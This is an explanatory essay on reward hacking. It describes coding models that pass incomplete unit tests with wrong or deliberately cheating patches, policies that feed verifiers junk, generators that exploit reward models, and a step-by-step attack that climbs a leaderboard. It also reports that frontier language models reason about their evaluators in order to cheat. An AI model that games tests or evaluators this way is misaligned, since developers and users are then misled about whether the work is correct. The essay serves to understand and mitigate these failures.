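# How Reinforcement Learning Finds Its Evaluator's Flaws: Exploration and Self-Chosen Inputs

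## What changes when the learner produces the outputs that are scored?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer model by trial and error. The model produces some behaviour, a scoring procedure turns that behaviour into a number (the reward), and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Nobody has to supply the right answer beforehand. For decades researchers applied the method mostly to games, robots and control problems. Developers now also use it on large language models, which power chatbots and coding assistants, after a first stage in which the model learns to imitate text. *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, in Science News, describes a typical case in which the Chinese company DeepSeek gave its models maths and programming problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

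The reward only stands in for what the designers want. Someone who wants software that works cannot check it in every circumstance, so they run some tests and count the passes. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write $r^*(x,y)$ for the *true reward*, the value that developers actually place on an output $y$ given a prompt $x$, and $\tilde r(x,y)$ for the *proxy reward*, the score that training uses. A proxy does harm when it ranks a worse output above a better one, but not when it scores every output ten points too high.

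The *evaluator* is whatever assigns the proxy reward, such as a person who rates replies, a program that runs tests or another neural network. An *evaluator flaw* is a region of possible outputs where the evaluator gives higher scores than the intended goal warrants, and an *exploit* is an output that scores well because of such a flaw. An exploit can be an honest mistake that the tests miss or a deliberate cheat. *Reward hacking* means that the proxy reward rises while the true reward stalls or falls, because the model is producing exploits. A formal definition that Wang and colleagues cite is narrower and requires the true reward to fall. The *policy* is the model under training, seen as a probability distribution over outputs. A language model can give different replies to the same prompt, and training changes how likely each one is.

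The best-known early case is an agent that OpenAI trained in 2016 to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress, and the team assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. The scoring code worked correctly. DeepMind (2020) later explained that the points for targets had changed the optimal behaviour from finishing the race to going in circles. The OpenAI post also grants that imperfect proxies often work well, which is largely why people still use them.

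### A test suite with a missing case

Coding models now train against unit tests, which are short programs that call a piece of code on a chosen input and compare the result with the expected one. In a common set-up, the model receives a software project and a description of a problem, edits the code, and earns its reward if the edited project passes a set of hidden tests. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) points out that passing these tests only approximates the real objective, a correct fix.

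*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, describes a task that requires a programming language to support assignment to "stepped slices" of a list. For example, `a[::-1] = b` should write the list `b` into the list `a` backwards. One model's patch (its proposed change to the code) copies the items across one at a time, which works when `a` and `b` are different lists. But when the command is `a[::-1] = a`, which should reverse the list in place, the patch overwrites some items before reading them, so `[1, 2, 3]` becomes `[1, 2, 1]` instead of `[3, 2, 1]`. The patch still passes every official test, because the tests only use two different lists.

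In another task from the same audit, the tests compared the lengths of two compressed files without decompressing them. A model's patch achieved the shorter length by cutting the end off a valid file, which made it unreadable. A comment in the code reads "Just force it to be strictly smaller if possible". A test suite gives the same result for this patch as for the list patch, even though this one looks like a cheat and the other looks like an oversight.

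Tests do let wrong patches through, but estimates of how often vary widely. Yao and colleagues examined 4,487 patches by leading models that had passed the tests of five benchmarks, and rejected 34.4 per cent of them. For each rejection, they required a new test that the reference solution passed and the patch failed, and a language-model reviewer had to agree that the task called for the tested behaviour. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined a coding model's training data, in which every patch had been included because it passed tests. A language-model reviewer judged 6.9 per cent of the 873 patches that differed from the reference fix to be wrong, including one that skipped the path the test checked. Rajan also reports a model review of DeepSWE, one of the five benchmarks that Yao and colleagues used, which found only 12 wrong patches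 among 1,344 that had passed. Yao and colleagues aim new tests at each patch's suspected weak points and count any violated requirement, which probably explains part of the gap.

### The two training loops

Whether a missing case matters for training depends on where the patches come from. Suppose a developer wants to teach a model the list task and others like it. In supervised learning, the developer first collects task descriptions, each paired with a patch that an engineer wrote. In reinforcement learning, the developer needs only the descriptions and the tests.

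| Step | Supervised learning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draw a task and its reference patch from the dataset | Draw a task from the dataset |
| 2 | Compute how probable the model makes the reference patch | Sample several patches from the model |
| 3 | Express the shortfall as an error, the loss | Run the tests on each patch and record the scores |
| 4 | Adjust the model to make the reference patch more probable | Adjust the model to make the higher-scoring patches more probable |
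| 5 | Draw the next pair, which the update has not affected | Draw the next task, for which the adjusted model writes the patches |

Step 4 works in much the same way in both columns. The algorithm computes a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model's numerical parameters improves the objective fastest, and takes a short step that way. The objectives themselves differ in one place. With $\theta$ for the parameters, $\pi_\theta$ for the policy and $D$ for the dataset, supervised learning looks for

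$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

and reinforcement learning for

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\tilde r(x,y)\right].$$

In the first expression the outputs $y$ come from the dataset, and changing $\theta$ does not alter them. In the second they come from $\pi_\theta$, so every update also changes the answers the evaluator scores next. People call training *on-policy* when it uses outputs the current policy has just produced. The essay *Setting ourselves up for exploitation* draws the same contrast between the closed, stationary dataset of supervised learning and the open, shifting one of reinforcement learning.

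Much current work on language models uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO samples a group of answers to one prompt and compares each score with the group's average. This average replaces the second network, typically as large as the policy, that earlier methods needed to estimate the expected score, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains. If one patch in a group of eight passes, the average is 0.125, so the passing patch is 0.875 above average and each of the others is 0.125 below. The algorithm scales these differences by the spread of the group's scores before applying them. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the differences are zero and the scores don't change the policy. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the model becomes more like the answers marked correct and less like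 the rest. The calculation doesn't include why an answer was marked correct, so training reinforces an exploit just as it would a real solution, as *Coding or Cheating?* points out about code.

Where no test suite exists, something else has to perform step 3. A *reward model* is a network trained on human or AI judgements, usually choices between two replies, to predict a score for replies that nobody has judged. A *verifier* accepts or rejects an answer. The unit tests are one example, as are a program that compares a final number with the known solution and a language model that checks whether the answer matches a reference.

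### An accuracy figure belongs to a set of answers

A careful developer measures an evaluator's accuracy before using it, by collecting some answers, establishing which are right, and counting how often the evaluator's verdict is correct. Suppose that the model makes 1,000 attempts at a hard version of the list task. Five of the patches are right. Ten have only the self-assignment error, which the unit tests miss, and the other 985 have faults that the tests detect. The tests give the right verdict on 990 patches, an accuracy of 99 per cent. But ten of the 15 patches that pass are wrong.

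Training reinforces the patches that pass, both the correct ones and the ones with the error. If the two kinds grow in proportion until they crowd out everything else, two-thirds of what the model writes will have the error, and the same tests will be right about only 33 per cent of these patches. In real training the proportions can change, and one kind can displace the other, but the tests don't favour the correct kind because both pass.

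The same 99 per cent accuracy can also be harmless. If 500 of the first 1,000 attempts had been right and the same ten errors had slipped through, about 2 per cent of the passing patches would have been wrong. So the developer cannot tell from the accuracy figure alone which situation lies ahead. The figure is even less informative if the developer measured it on patches by engineers, who may never have made the self-assignment mistake. Writing the missing test is the obvious remedy, though more complete tests had mixed results against reward hacking when *SpecBench* (2026) tried them on coding agents.

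Something close to this has happened in real training runs. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) took a small language model that verified maths answers and trained it further to verify. On a fixed set of hard-to-judge answers, the share of correct answers it recognised rose from 49 to 62 per cent, and the share of its accepted answers that were correct rose from 68 to 73 per cent. They then used it, behind a rule-based check, as the reward in GRPO training. After about 450 rounds the reward shot up, but GPT-4o's scores for samples of the same policy's answers, used as an independent reference, fell steeply towards the end. The policy had largely stopped doing mathematics and was submitting a lone "{" or long runs of gibberish, which the verifier accepted. With the original verifier, which was less accurate on the fixed set, the reward and the reference scores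 did not diverge in this way.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, repeated the comparison and got the same order. On the policy's ordinary answers, the further-trained verifier had an accuracy of 0.979 and the original 0.933. On hard problems, training exploited the more accurate verifier in three runs out of three and the less accurate one in a single run. They had first planted such junk answers in the policy with a short round of supervised training, in which junk made up about a quarter of the examples, so the runs show which verifier is easier to exploit but not how often this would happen without the planting. A more accurate verifier is not always easier to exploit. Huang and colleagues also trained against a third verifier, which gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning. It was more accurate than the other two on the fixed set, and its rewards tracked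 GPT-4o's throughout.

How much an evaluator's flaws matter depends on how it is used. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, separates uses by whether anything searches for outputs that score well. When a verifier filters an existing collection of recordings, those recordings were produced without access to its verdicts and its mistakes average out, so average accuracy is about the right measure. When the verifier serves as a training reward, it needs to have no exploitable region that the policy can reach, because one rare kind of wrongly accepted behaviour may be enough to spoil training. This argument rests partly on language models, and according to the survey, nobody has yet made the corresponding controlled measurement on robots.

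### Does anything search for the flaws?

Some recent language models do appear to look for ways to cheat. The forum post *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* contrasts earlier systems, which found exploits through random exploration, with newer ones that often reason about how they are being evaluated and then act on it. This describes the behavior of trained models. The training algorithm does not reason, but it was enough to make the boat circle the lagoon.

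People disagree about whether gradient-based training searches for its evaluator's mistakes. Some say it doesn't, because it is local and has no intentions. Each update is a short step that depends on a handful of sampled outputs, and a flaw that none of those outputs touches has no influence on it. Others say the search happens because the policy produces the answers that the evaluator judges. When the evaluator overrates an answer, training makes similar answers more probable, and the next batch lands nearer the flaw. Both sides can accept every row of the table above. They still need to settle how far a policy's own sampling reaches into the space of possible outputs, and whether training gets from there to the evaluator's errors often enough to be called an adversary.

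## Does a fixed dataset keep a learner away from the evaluator's flaws?

A model that learns from fixed examples copies the mistakes in them, but nothing in the training pushes it to make those mistakes more often than the examples do. Suppose that a developer collects 10,000 engineers' patches for the list task and others like it, and that 100 of them contain the self-assignment error. The patches are the labels here, so 1 per cent of the labels are wrong. Write $q$ for the probability that the trained model produces a patch with the error. Leaving out a constant, the average supervised loss is

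$$L(q) = -0.99\,\ln(1-q) - 0.01\,\ln q,$$

which is smallest at $q = 0.01$. Below that value the model fits the 100 bad patches too poorly, and above it the 9,900 good ones.

Reinforcement learning on the same two kinds of patch does not settle at such a point. If the evaluator gives good patches 0.80 on average and patches with the error 0.81, the expected score is $0.80 + 0.01q$. This keeps rising until $q = 1$, when every patch has the error, although a real run may stop long before then or a penalty may keep $q$ lower.

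The 1 per cent is an average, so it can hide a systematic fault. If one engineer wrote all the patches for reversing a list in place and got every one wrong, the model will probably get that task wrong nearly every time, but it will still make such errors only where the dataset contains them.

A theorem supports this picture under one condition. Language models first learn by next-token prediction, which means assigning a probability to each word or word fragment given the ones before it. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) first consider the case where some setting of the model's parameters could reproduce the source of the data exactly. With enough examples, the distribution of the trained model's complete outputs then comes close to that of the data. For any measure of quality between 0 and 1, the model's average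 falls short of the data's by at most the Hellinger distance between the two distributions. If that distance is 0.02 and the measure gives 1 to a patch without the error and 0 to a patch with it, the model makes the error at most 3 per cent of the time. The bound does not depend on output length. In the realistic case, where no setting of the parameters can match the source, the guarantee weakens as outputs get longer, and Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no objective of the next-token type can avoid this in general.

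Cohen and Hutter base a safety argument on this copying in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, an undated manuscript hosted by the funder Open Philanthropy. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so an AI system that did so after training to imitate people would be a very bad imitation and easy to tell from a person. They say imitation training pushes a system towards "indistinguishability from humans", whereas reinforcement learning trains an agent to be as competent as possible, whether or not the result resembles anything a person would do.

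One of the six objections they answer, which they take from David Krueger, is that "achieve X optimally" is often a simpler rule than "achieve X as a human would", so a learner might settle on the first. They reply that a predictor has to account for the whole dataset, and that a rule under which people act like people in most situations and like perfect optimizers in a few special ones would be more complicated. They add that no human behaviour in the data is optimal in the relevant sense. This seems right, but the argument is about an advanced imitator that already copies well, and about a catastrophe that no person in the data ever caused. It gives no assurance against faults that people do have, such as the bad patches, and little against what a weaker imitator does in situations that the data never covered.

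### Small slips add up

An imitator can get into such situations by itself. A model that learns to drive from recordings of a good driver trains only on the positions that driver gets into. If it steers slightly wrong, the car ends up nearer the verge than in any recording, and there the model is more likely to steer wrong again. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, traced the problem to the assumption that training and test inputs come from the same distribution, which fails because the learned policy influences its own later inputs.

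Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result as a bound. If a policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations that the expert meets, and a task takes $T$ steps, then its total cost $J$ satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon,$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the learned policy and $\pi^*$ the expert's. Independent slips would add only $T\epsilon$. The square appears because one slip can spoil all the steps after it. Take a sequence of yes-or-no outputs in which each depends on the one before, so that a slip makes everything after it wrong until a second slip happens to undo the first. With a slip rate of 1 per cent over 100 steps, a formula that Ross and colleagues give for a problem of this kind yields about 29 wrong outputs on average, compared with 1 if the slips stayed separate.

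How quickly the error grows depends on the type of action. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes the problem as fairly benign when actions are discrete, with growth that is at most quadratic. When actions are continuous, as with a robot's joint angles, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that would settle down after a disturbance if left alone. Engineers sometimes have a robot carry out several actions per decision because making fewer decisions gives it fewer chances to drift.

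The standard fix is DAgger (dataset aggregation), an algorithm introduced by Ross and colleagues. The learner first imitates the expert's recordings. It then acts on its own, and the expert labels each situation it reached with the right action. The developer adds these labels to the dataset, retrains the learner, and repeats the process. If the expert could recover from any of the learner's mistakes within a few steps, the performance gap between learner and expert grows with $T$ rather than $T^2$. DAgger gains nothing when a single mistake is unrecoverable, and *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case it does no better than plain imitation. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still treats DAgger as a standard method and uses a variant of it.

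Compounding error is a weakness of fixed data, but it differs from reward hacking. The car drifts off the road because the model lacks examples near the verge, and no evaluator gives it a higher score for being there. DAgger also shows that self-chosen inputs are not always harmful. The learner's own behaviour determines which inputs are labelled next, and the learner improves because a competent expert supplies each label.

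### Values for actions that nobody took

Offline reinforcement learning is a harder test of the idea that a fixed dataset protects a learner from the evaluator's flaws. The learner must find a good policy from recordings of some agent's behaviour and rewards, without acting itself. This is attractive in medicine and robotics, where trial and error is expensive or dangerous.

Many of the algorithms estimate a value $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward to expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. For each recorded step, which led from $s$ to a new situation $s'$ and earned a reward $r$, they move $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

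$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

The factor $\gamma$, a little below 1, gives later rewards less weight. The recordings supply $r$ and $s'$ but not $a'$. The maximum is taken over every action available in $s'$, including actions nobody tried there, whose values the network can only extrapolate.

Suppose ten untried actions are each really worth 5 points, and the value network's estimates are right on average but scatter around 5 with a standard deviation of 2. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 8 on average. The algorithm uses this 8 in the target for the previous step, and the overestimate then spreads to earlier steps. The finished policy also chooses whichever action has the highest estimate. The value network has therefore become the evaluator, and it has flaws even if every recorded reward is correct.

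Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, called the underlying fault *extrapolation error* and tested it on a simulated one-legged hopping robot. They gave a standard algorithm three different batches of data:

- a million steps from an agent that acted with a lot of added noise, so the data covered many situations
- the same stream of data that a second, active agent was producing and learning from at that moment
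- a million steps from an agent that had already learned to hop well

The offline learner did badly on all three batches. On the second, it did much worse than the active agent in every trial, although both used the same algorithm on the same data. On the expert's data, it soon preferred actions that the expert never took, because the network overestimated them, and its value estimates diverged. An agent that can act would try the overrated action, receive a lower reward than it predicted and lower its estimate, but an offline learner can't make that correction. Fujimoto and colleagues proposed restricting the learner to actions similar to those in the batch, which allowed it to learn from fixed data.

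Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney studied the second situation much more closely in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They modelled their set-up on a 1963 experiment in which two young animals saw the same things, but only the one that controlled where the pair went developed normal vision. In their "tandem", an active agent plays an Atari game and a passive twin trains on the same data in the same order. Across 57 games, the passive twin generally failed to learn to play well. In about 12 of them, it strongly overestimated some values, and the overestimation grew as training went on.

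Overestimation happens, but it does not explain the whole failure. When Ostrovski and colleagues computed the passive twin's targets from the active agent's values, the overestimation disappeared but most of the performance gap remained. In another version, they copied a well-trained agent, froze the original, and trained the copy on the original's play. The copy's performance collapsed in all but the easiest games. It collapsed even when they removed the maximum from the target and used ordinary supervised regression to train the copy to predict the scores the frozen agent went on to earn. The predictions were accurate for the actions the frozen agent usually took but often wrong for rare ones, and a player that chooses the action with the highest prediction can be led to a bad action by a single large overestimate. This last experiment is the most informative here because the learning was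 purely supervised and the data fixed, and the damage came from choosing actions by their highest predicted score.

How well the twin learns depends heavily on how much of the game its data covers. It did better when the active agent took more random actions, and it declined more slowly when the store of past play was larger. Ostrovski and colleagues suspect that others had succeeded with offline learning because they used 200 million recorded steps, while the tandem kept one million. Letting the twin play a little helped most. When 10 to 20 per cent of its training data came from its own games, the gap between it and the active agent shrank substantially, and when half did, the gap disappeared.

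### Fixed pairs of answers

Language models have their own form of training on a fixed dataset of judgements. In *direct preference optimization* (DPO), the developer starts with prompts, each with two answers and a record of which one a person preferred. Nobody trains a separate reward model, and the policy produces no new answers during training. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, the loss is

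$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training, $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the training keeps the policy close to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

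In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that the quality of answers does not improve steadily even when there is no reward model to exploit. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related losses at seven values of $\beta$, and GPT-4 compared the results with the summaries in the dataset. As the models moved further from their starting point, the win rate rose and then fell. Under the looser settings, it often peaked after a quarter of a single pass through the data. The curve that earlier work had fitted to reinforcement learning against a reward model also fitted these results. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest deteriorated much less.

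Part of the reason is that the loss compares answers only within the dataset, so many different policies achieve the same loss. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible answers. One person prefers the first to the second, another prefers the reverse, and nobody has seen the third. The loss is at its minimum if the policy splits its probability evenly between the first two, but also if it always gives the third. In a slightly larger toy problem, they saw probability move from both answers in the dataset to answers outside it.

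Preference pairs also differ from the examples that an imitator copies, because a pair shows only a direction to move in, not what to produce. If one kind of answer always wins, the DPO loss keeps falling however far the policy moves toward it. People tend to prefer somewhat longer answers, and earlier work that Rafailov and colleagues cite found that DPO-trained models wrote longer and longer ones without winning more often after a certain point. Correcting for length did not solve the problem. IPO, one of the three losses, aims for a fixed margin between the two answers instead of an ever larger one. It over-optimized less, and hardly at all with the largest model, which fits this explanation.

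Later work has treated the problem as established. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) proposes reweighting as a remedy. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, explain that ordinary DPO has weak guarantees because it can end up far from the best policy in the data unless the data cover everything that any candidate policy might do. Their method divides the pairs into several subsets and trains one policy on each. An answer then gets roughly the lowest probability that any of these policies gives it, so an answer that only one of them overrates gains little. The method did better than DPO on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and still performed well at 34 billion.

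Some evidence also supports the opposite remedy, training more on the policy's own outputs. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) cites several studies in which preference learning often did better with fresh samples than with fixed ones, although it goes on to defend learning from fixed samples. Lack of control over the training data can be part of the problem for DPO, as for the passive Atari player.

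### A gradient through the evaluator

When the evaluator is a neural network and the output is an image or a video, training can reach the evaluator's flaws without having to stumble on them. Image generators of the *diffusion* type start from random noise and remove a little of it at each of several dozen steps until a picture $x$ remains. Every step is differentiable, and so is a reward model that scores the picture. The chain rule therefore gives

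$$\nabla_\theta\, r(x) = \left(\frac{\partial x}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_x r(x).$$

The last factor describes how a slight change to each individual pixel would affect the score. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't have this information, so its updates point towards differences that happened to occur among the sampled pictures.

In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) trained the image generator Stable Diffusion in this way, using a method called DRaFT. One evaluator was a network that rates the beauty of pictures from 1 to 10, and the prompts were the names of 45 common animals. DRaFT raised the score more than 200 times faster than a reinforcement learning method. The pictures improved at first, but then they all came out nearly the same.

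In another experiment, Clark and colleagues applied the same method with a standard image classifier as the evaluator, rewarding the generator when the classifier labelled a picture made from the prompt "mouse" as "cat". The resulting animals kept roughly the shape of a mouse but had cat-like textures, and the classifier took them for cats. These pictures are a form of *adversarial example*, an input constructed to make a classifier err. Usually, an attacker starts with a real photograph and uses the gradient to adjust its pixels, often so slightly that a person sees no difference. In both cases, the classifier learned from a fixed set of labelled pictures and may do very well on others from the same source, but it gets the constructed ones wrong because someone is optimizing the input.

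The sameness of the DRaFT pictures is, on its own, poor evidence of a flaw in the evaluator. Clark and colleagues took it as a sign of deficiencies in the reward, which their method could help to find and fix. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) argues that it follows from maximizing expected reward, whatever the reward is. The second view is right about loss of variety. If each picture is scored separately, a generator that always makes the single highest-scoring picture is optimal, just as $q = 1$ was optimal in the example of the patches, and that would be true even with a perfect judge of beauty. The cat-textured mouse is much better evidence of a flaw, because a person can see that the evaluator is wrong about it.

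In a clearer case, *CoRe* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) tuned a video generator against a frozen reward model that scores half-finished videos in the generator's own compressed format. The reward rose quickly, but the videos began to blur around the 15th update, showed grid-like patterns by the 24th, and had collapsed by the 100th. A second run added a term that kept training the generator on real videos. This slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Over 1,000 updates, the average reward rose from 0.64 to 0.74, while a measure of movement in the videos fell from 68 to 28. By then the reward model scored the generator's output at 0.78 and real videos at 0.54.

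Su and colleagues argue that the collapse happened because the reward model had no training data in the regions "that optimization itself creates", not because it was inaccurate in general. Consistent with this, the collapse did not occur when they kept refitting the reward model on the generator's latest videos and also tied the generator closely to real videos. Refitting without the full set of ties still led to collapse after a few hundred updates.

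A generator can exploit a reward's flaws even without being trained on it. *Are we really tilting?* (2026) keeps a large image generator's parameters fixed and uses the reward to steer each picture as it forms. With a reward for blueness and a prompt for an artist and candles, simple steering produced a flat blue image with neither. A damped version produced a very blue picture that included both.

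Direct access to the evaluator's gradient may make a method more prone to reward hacking, but artefacts also appear without it. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a hypothesis from earlier work that this access makes methods like DRaFT more vulnerable, and the speed of the collapses fits it. The same paper finds that generators trained by reinforcement learning also learn to make unrealistic pictures full of artefacts, across a wide range of rewards. McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, saw artefacts when they ran a reinforcement learning method for a long time, and fewer with their own method, which also works without the evaluator's gradient. They attribute the artefacts to the change of objective. In the first stage of training, the dataset determines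 a unique best solution, and every update pulls the generator back towards it. Tuning on a reward removes that pull, so anything the reward doesn't measure can drift. For example, a reward for legible lettering may let the rest of the picture get worse.

### Whether the optimizer can move the question

A useful way to separate the safe cases from the others is by whether the optimizer can change which inputs the evaluator scores. The use of gradients does not separate them, because imitation, value learning, DPO and DRaFT all use gradients. In imitation, the optimizer cannot change the inputs, because engineers have already written the patches. In offline value learning, the recorded steps are also fixed, but the maximum is taken over all possible actions and selects whichever one the value network rates highest. In DRaFT, every update changes the next image that the reward model scores.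 Planning inside a learned world model belongs with these last two, because the planner chooses which imagined futures to score.

DPO is a less clear case. People judged only the fixed pairs, and training never scores a new answer. However, its inventors derived the loss from a formula for the policy that is optimal under a given reward, and that formula assigns a probability to every possible answer. The loss therefore has optimization toward a reward built into it. As Barla and colleagues put it, DPO still maximizes an estimated reward as though the estimate were perfect, including where it has no data. Even so, some of what Rafailov and colleagues observed looks more like drift toward answers nobody judged than a search for high scores, and it is hard to tell from a falling win rate which of the two occurred.

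Choosing its own inputs harms a learner only if the evaluator gives bad answers on them. Sometimes the new inputs bring corrections instead. DAgger sends the situations its learner reaches to an expert who knows what to do in them, and the Atari player that produces part of its own data finds out what its overrated moves really earn. But the game score that the Atari player learns about is still a proxy. OpenAI's boat could interact with its game as much as it needed, and it learned accurately how many points the lagoon yields. Acting in the world can correct a learner's estimate of the proxy reward, but it doesn't change any gap between the proxy and the true reward.

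Unit tests also belong on the movable side, since the policy writes every patch they check. Unlike a reward model for images, a unit test returns only a pass or a fail and no gradient, which slows the optimizer down.

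## How can an optimizer that knows nothing of its evaluator find a flaw?

An optimizer can find an evaluator's errors from scores alone if it can get many scores and combine them. In a machine learning competition, for example, the organizer publishes a set of inputs, such as photographs, and hides the correct labels. Competitors submit lists of predicted labels, and a public leaderboard shows what share of each list is correct. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a way to climb such a leaderboard without looking at the inputs.

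The leaderboard is the evaluator here, and the true reward is accuracy on photographs in general. The flaw is that the score depends on one finite set of labels, so a list can match that set better than chance even if its maker has no skill.

### A majority vote of random guesses

Suppose that every label is either yes or no. The attack has four steps:

1. Submit $k$ lists of random labels.
2. Write down the score of each list.
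3. Discard the lists that score below one half.
4. For each photograph, take the majority vote of the remaining lists, and submit the result.

*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) includes code for a later version of the attack, which changes step 3. The code flips every label in the low-scoring lists instead of discarding those lists, so a list that scored 49.6 per cent then scores 50.4. The attack therefore uses all $k$ lists.

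With 10,000 hidden labels, a random list scores 50 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. If the attacker submits 400 lists and flips those that score below 50 per cent, every list then scores at least 50 per cent, and the average is about 50.4. Each list is therefore right about any one photograph with a probability of about 0.504. The 400 votes on that photograph contain on average 3.2 more right votes than wrong ones, and chance typically moves this difference up or down by about 20. This small surplus is enough to make the majority right on about 56 per cent of photographs, which is the vote's score. If the attacker discards the low-scoring lists instead of flipping them, half as many votes remain and the score is about 54.5 per cent.

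The vote's true accuracy is still 50 per cent. Blum and Hardt simulated a competition with 12,000 labels and used 4,000 of them for the leaderboard. On the other 8,000, the vote did no better than chance, because those labels had not affected any of the scores.

The same calculation works for any number of lists $k$ and labels $n$. The average edge of a flipped list is $1/\sqrt{2\pi n}$, so the surplus of right votes is $2k/\sqrt{2\pi n}$. The scatter is only $\sqrt{k}$. Dividing one by the other and using the normal distribution gives an expected score of about

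$$\frac12+\frac1\pi\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

as long as $k$ is much smaller than $n$. The gain grows with the square root of the number of submissions because the surplus grows with $k$ and the scatter with $\sqrt{k}$.

An attacker who submits random lists and simply keeps the best one gains much less. The highest of $k$ random scores lies at most about $\sqrt{2\ln k}$ standard deviations above the average, which puts it near

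$$\frac12+\sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{2n}}.$$

The logarithm grows so slowly that extra submissions hardly help. For 10,000 hidden labels, the expected scores are:

| Submissions | Best single list | Majority vote | True skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.3% | 53.2% | 50% |
| 400 | 51.5% | 56.3% | 50% |
| 1,600 | 51.7% | 62.5% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 51.9% | 78.8% | 50% |

Statisticians study this difference as *adaptive data analysis*, in which the results of earlier tests influence later tests on the same data. The usual guarantees assume no such influence. For $k$ lists fixed in advance and scored on $n$ labels, the probability that any score misses its true value by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$. With 400 lists and 10,000 labels, all the scores are within 2.2 percentage points of the truth with at least 95 per cent probability. The vote is the 401st list, and its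 score is 6 points off. The guarantee does not cover it because its contents depend on the first 400 scores. The problem is not limited to this attack. Hardt cites proofs that, under a standard assumption about computational hardness, no efficient procedure can keep its answers accurate for many more than $n^2$ adaptively chosen questions.

The attack needs fairly precise scores. In Hardt's simulations, adding random noise about three times as wide as the natural spread of the scores removed most of the gain. In the example with 400 lists, this much noise would bring the vote down to about 52 per cent.

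### Why a decade of ImageNet did so little harm

People have used real benchmarks in this adaptive way for years, and the damage looks surprisingly small. For about a decade, researchers compared image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and often adjusted their models to do better on the same test photographs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set of 10,000 photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Every model did worse on it, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The accuracy of the model that had done best on the old test fell from 83 to 72 per cent.

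The pattern across models does not fit the leaderboard attack, although the lower scores on the new photographs resemble its effect. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and each point gained on the old test went with a gain of 1.1 points on the new one, or 1.7 on CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark. If the attack were the cause, later models should have had the most inflated scores, because they came out of more rounds of adjustment, and progress on the new photographs should have flattened out. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest of the candidate photographs, they recovered the original accuracies almost exactly.

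Blum and Hardt found little overfitting in a real contest either. They examined 1,785 submissions from 200 teams predicting the quality of photographs. The public scores differed from the scores on separate labels by no more than chance would produce.

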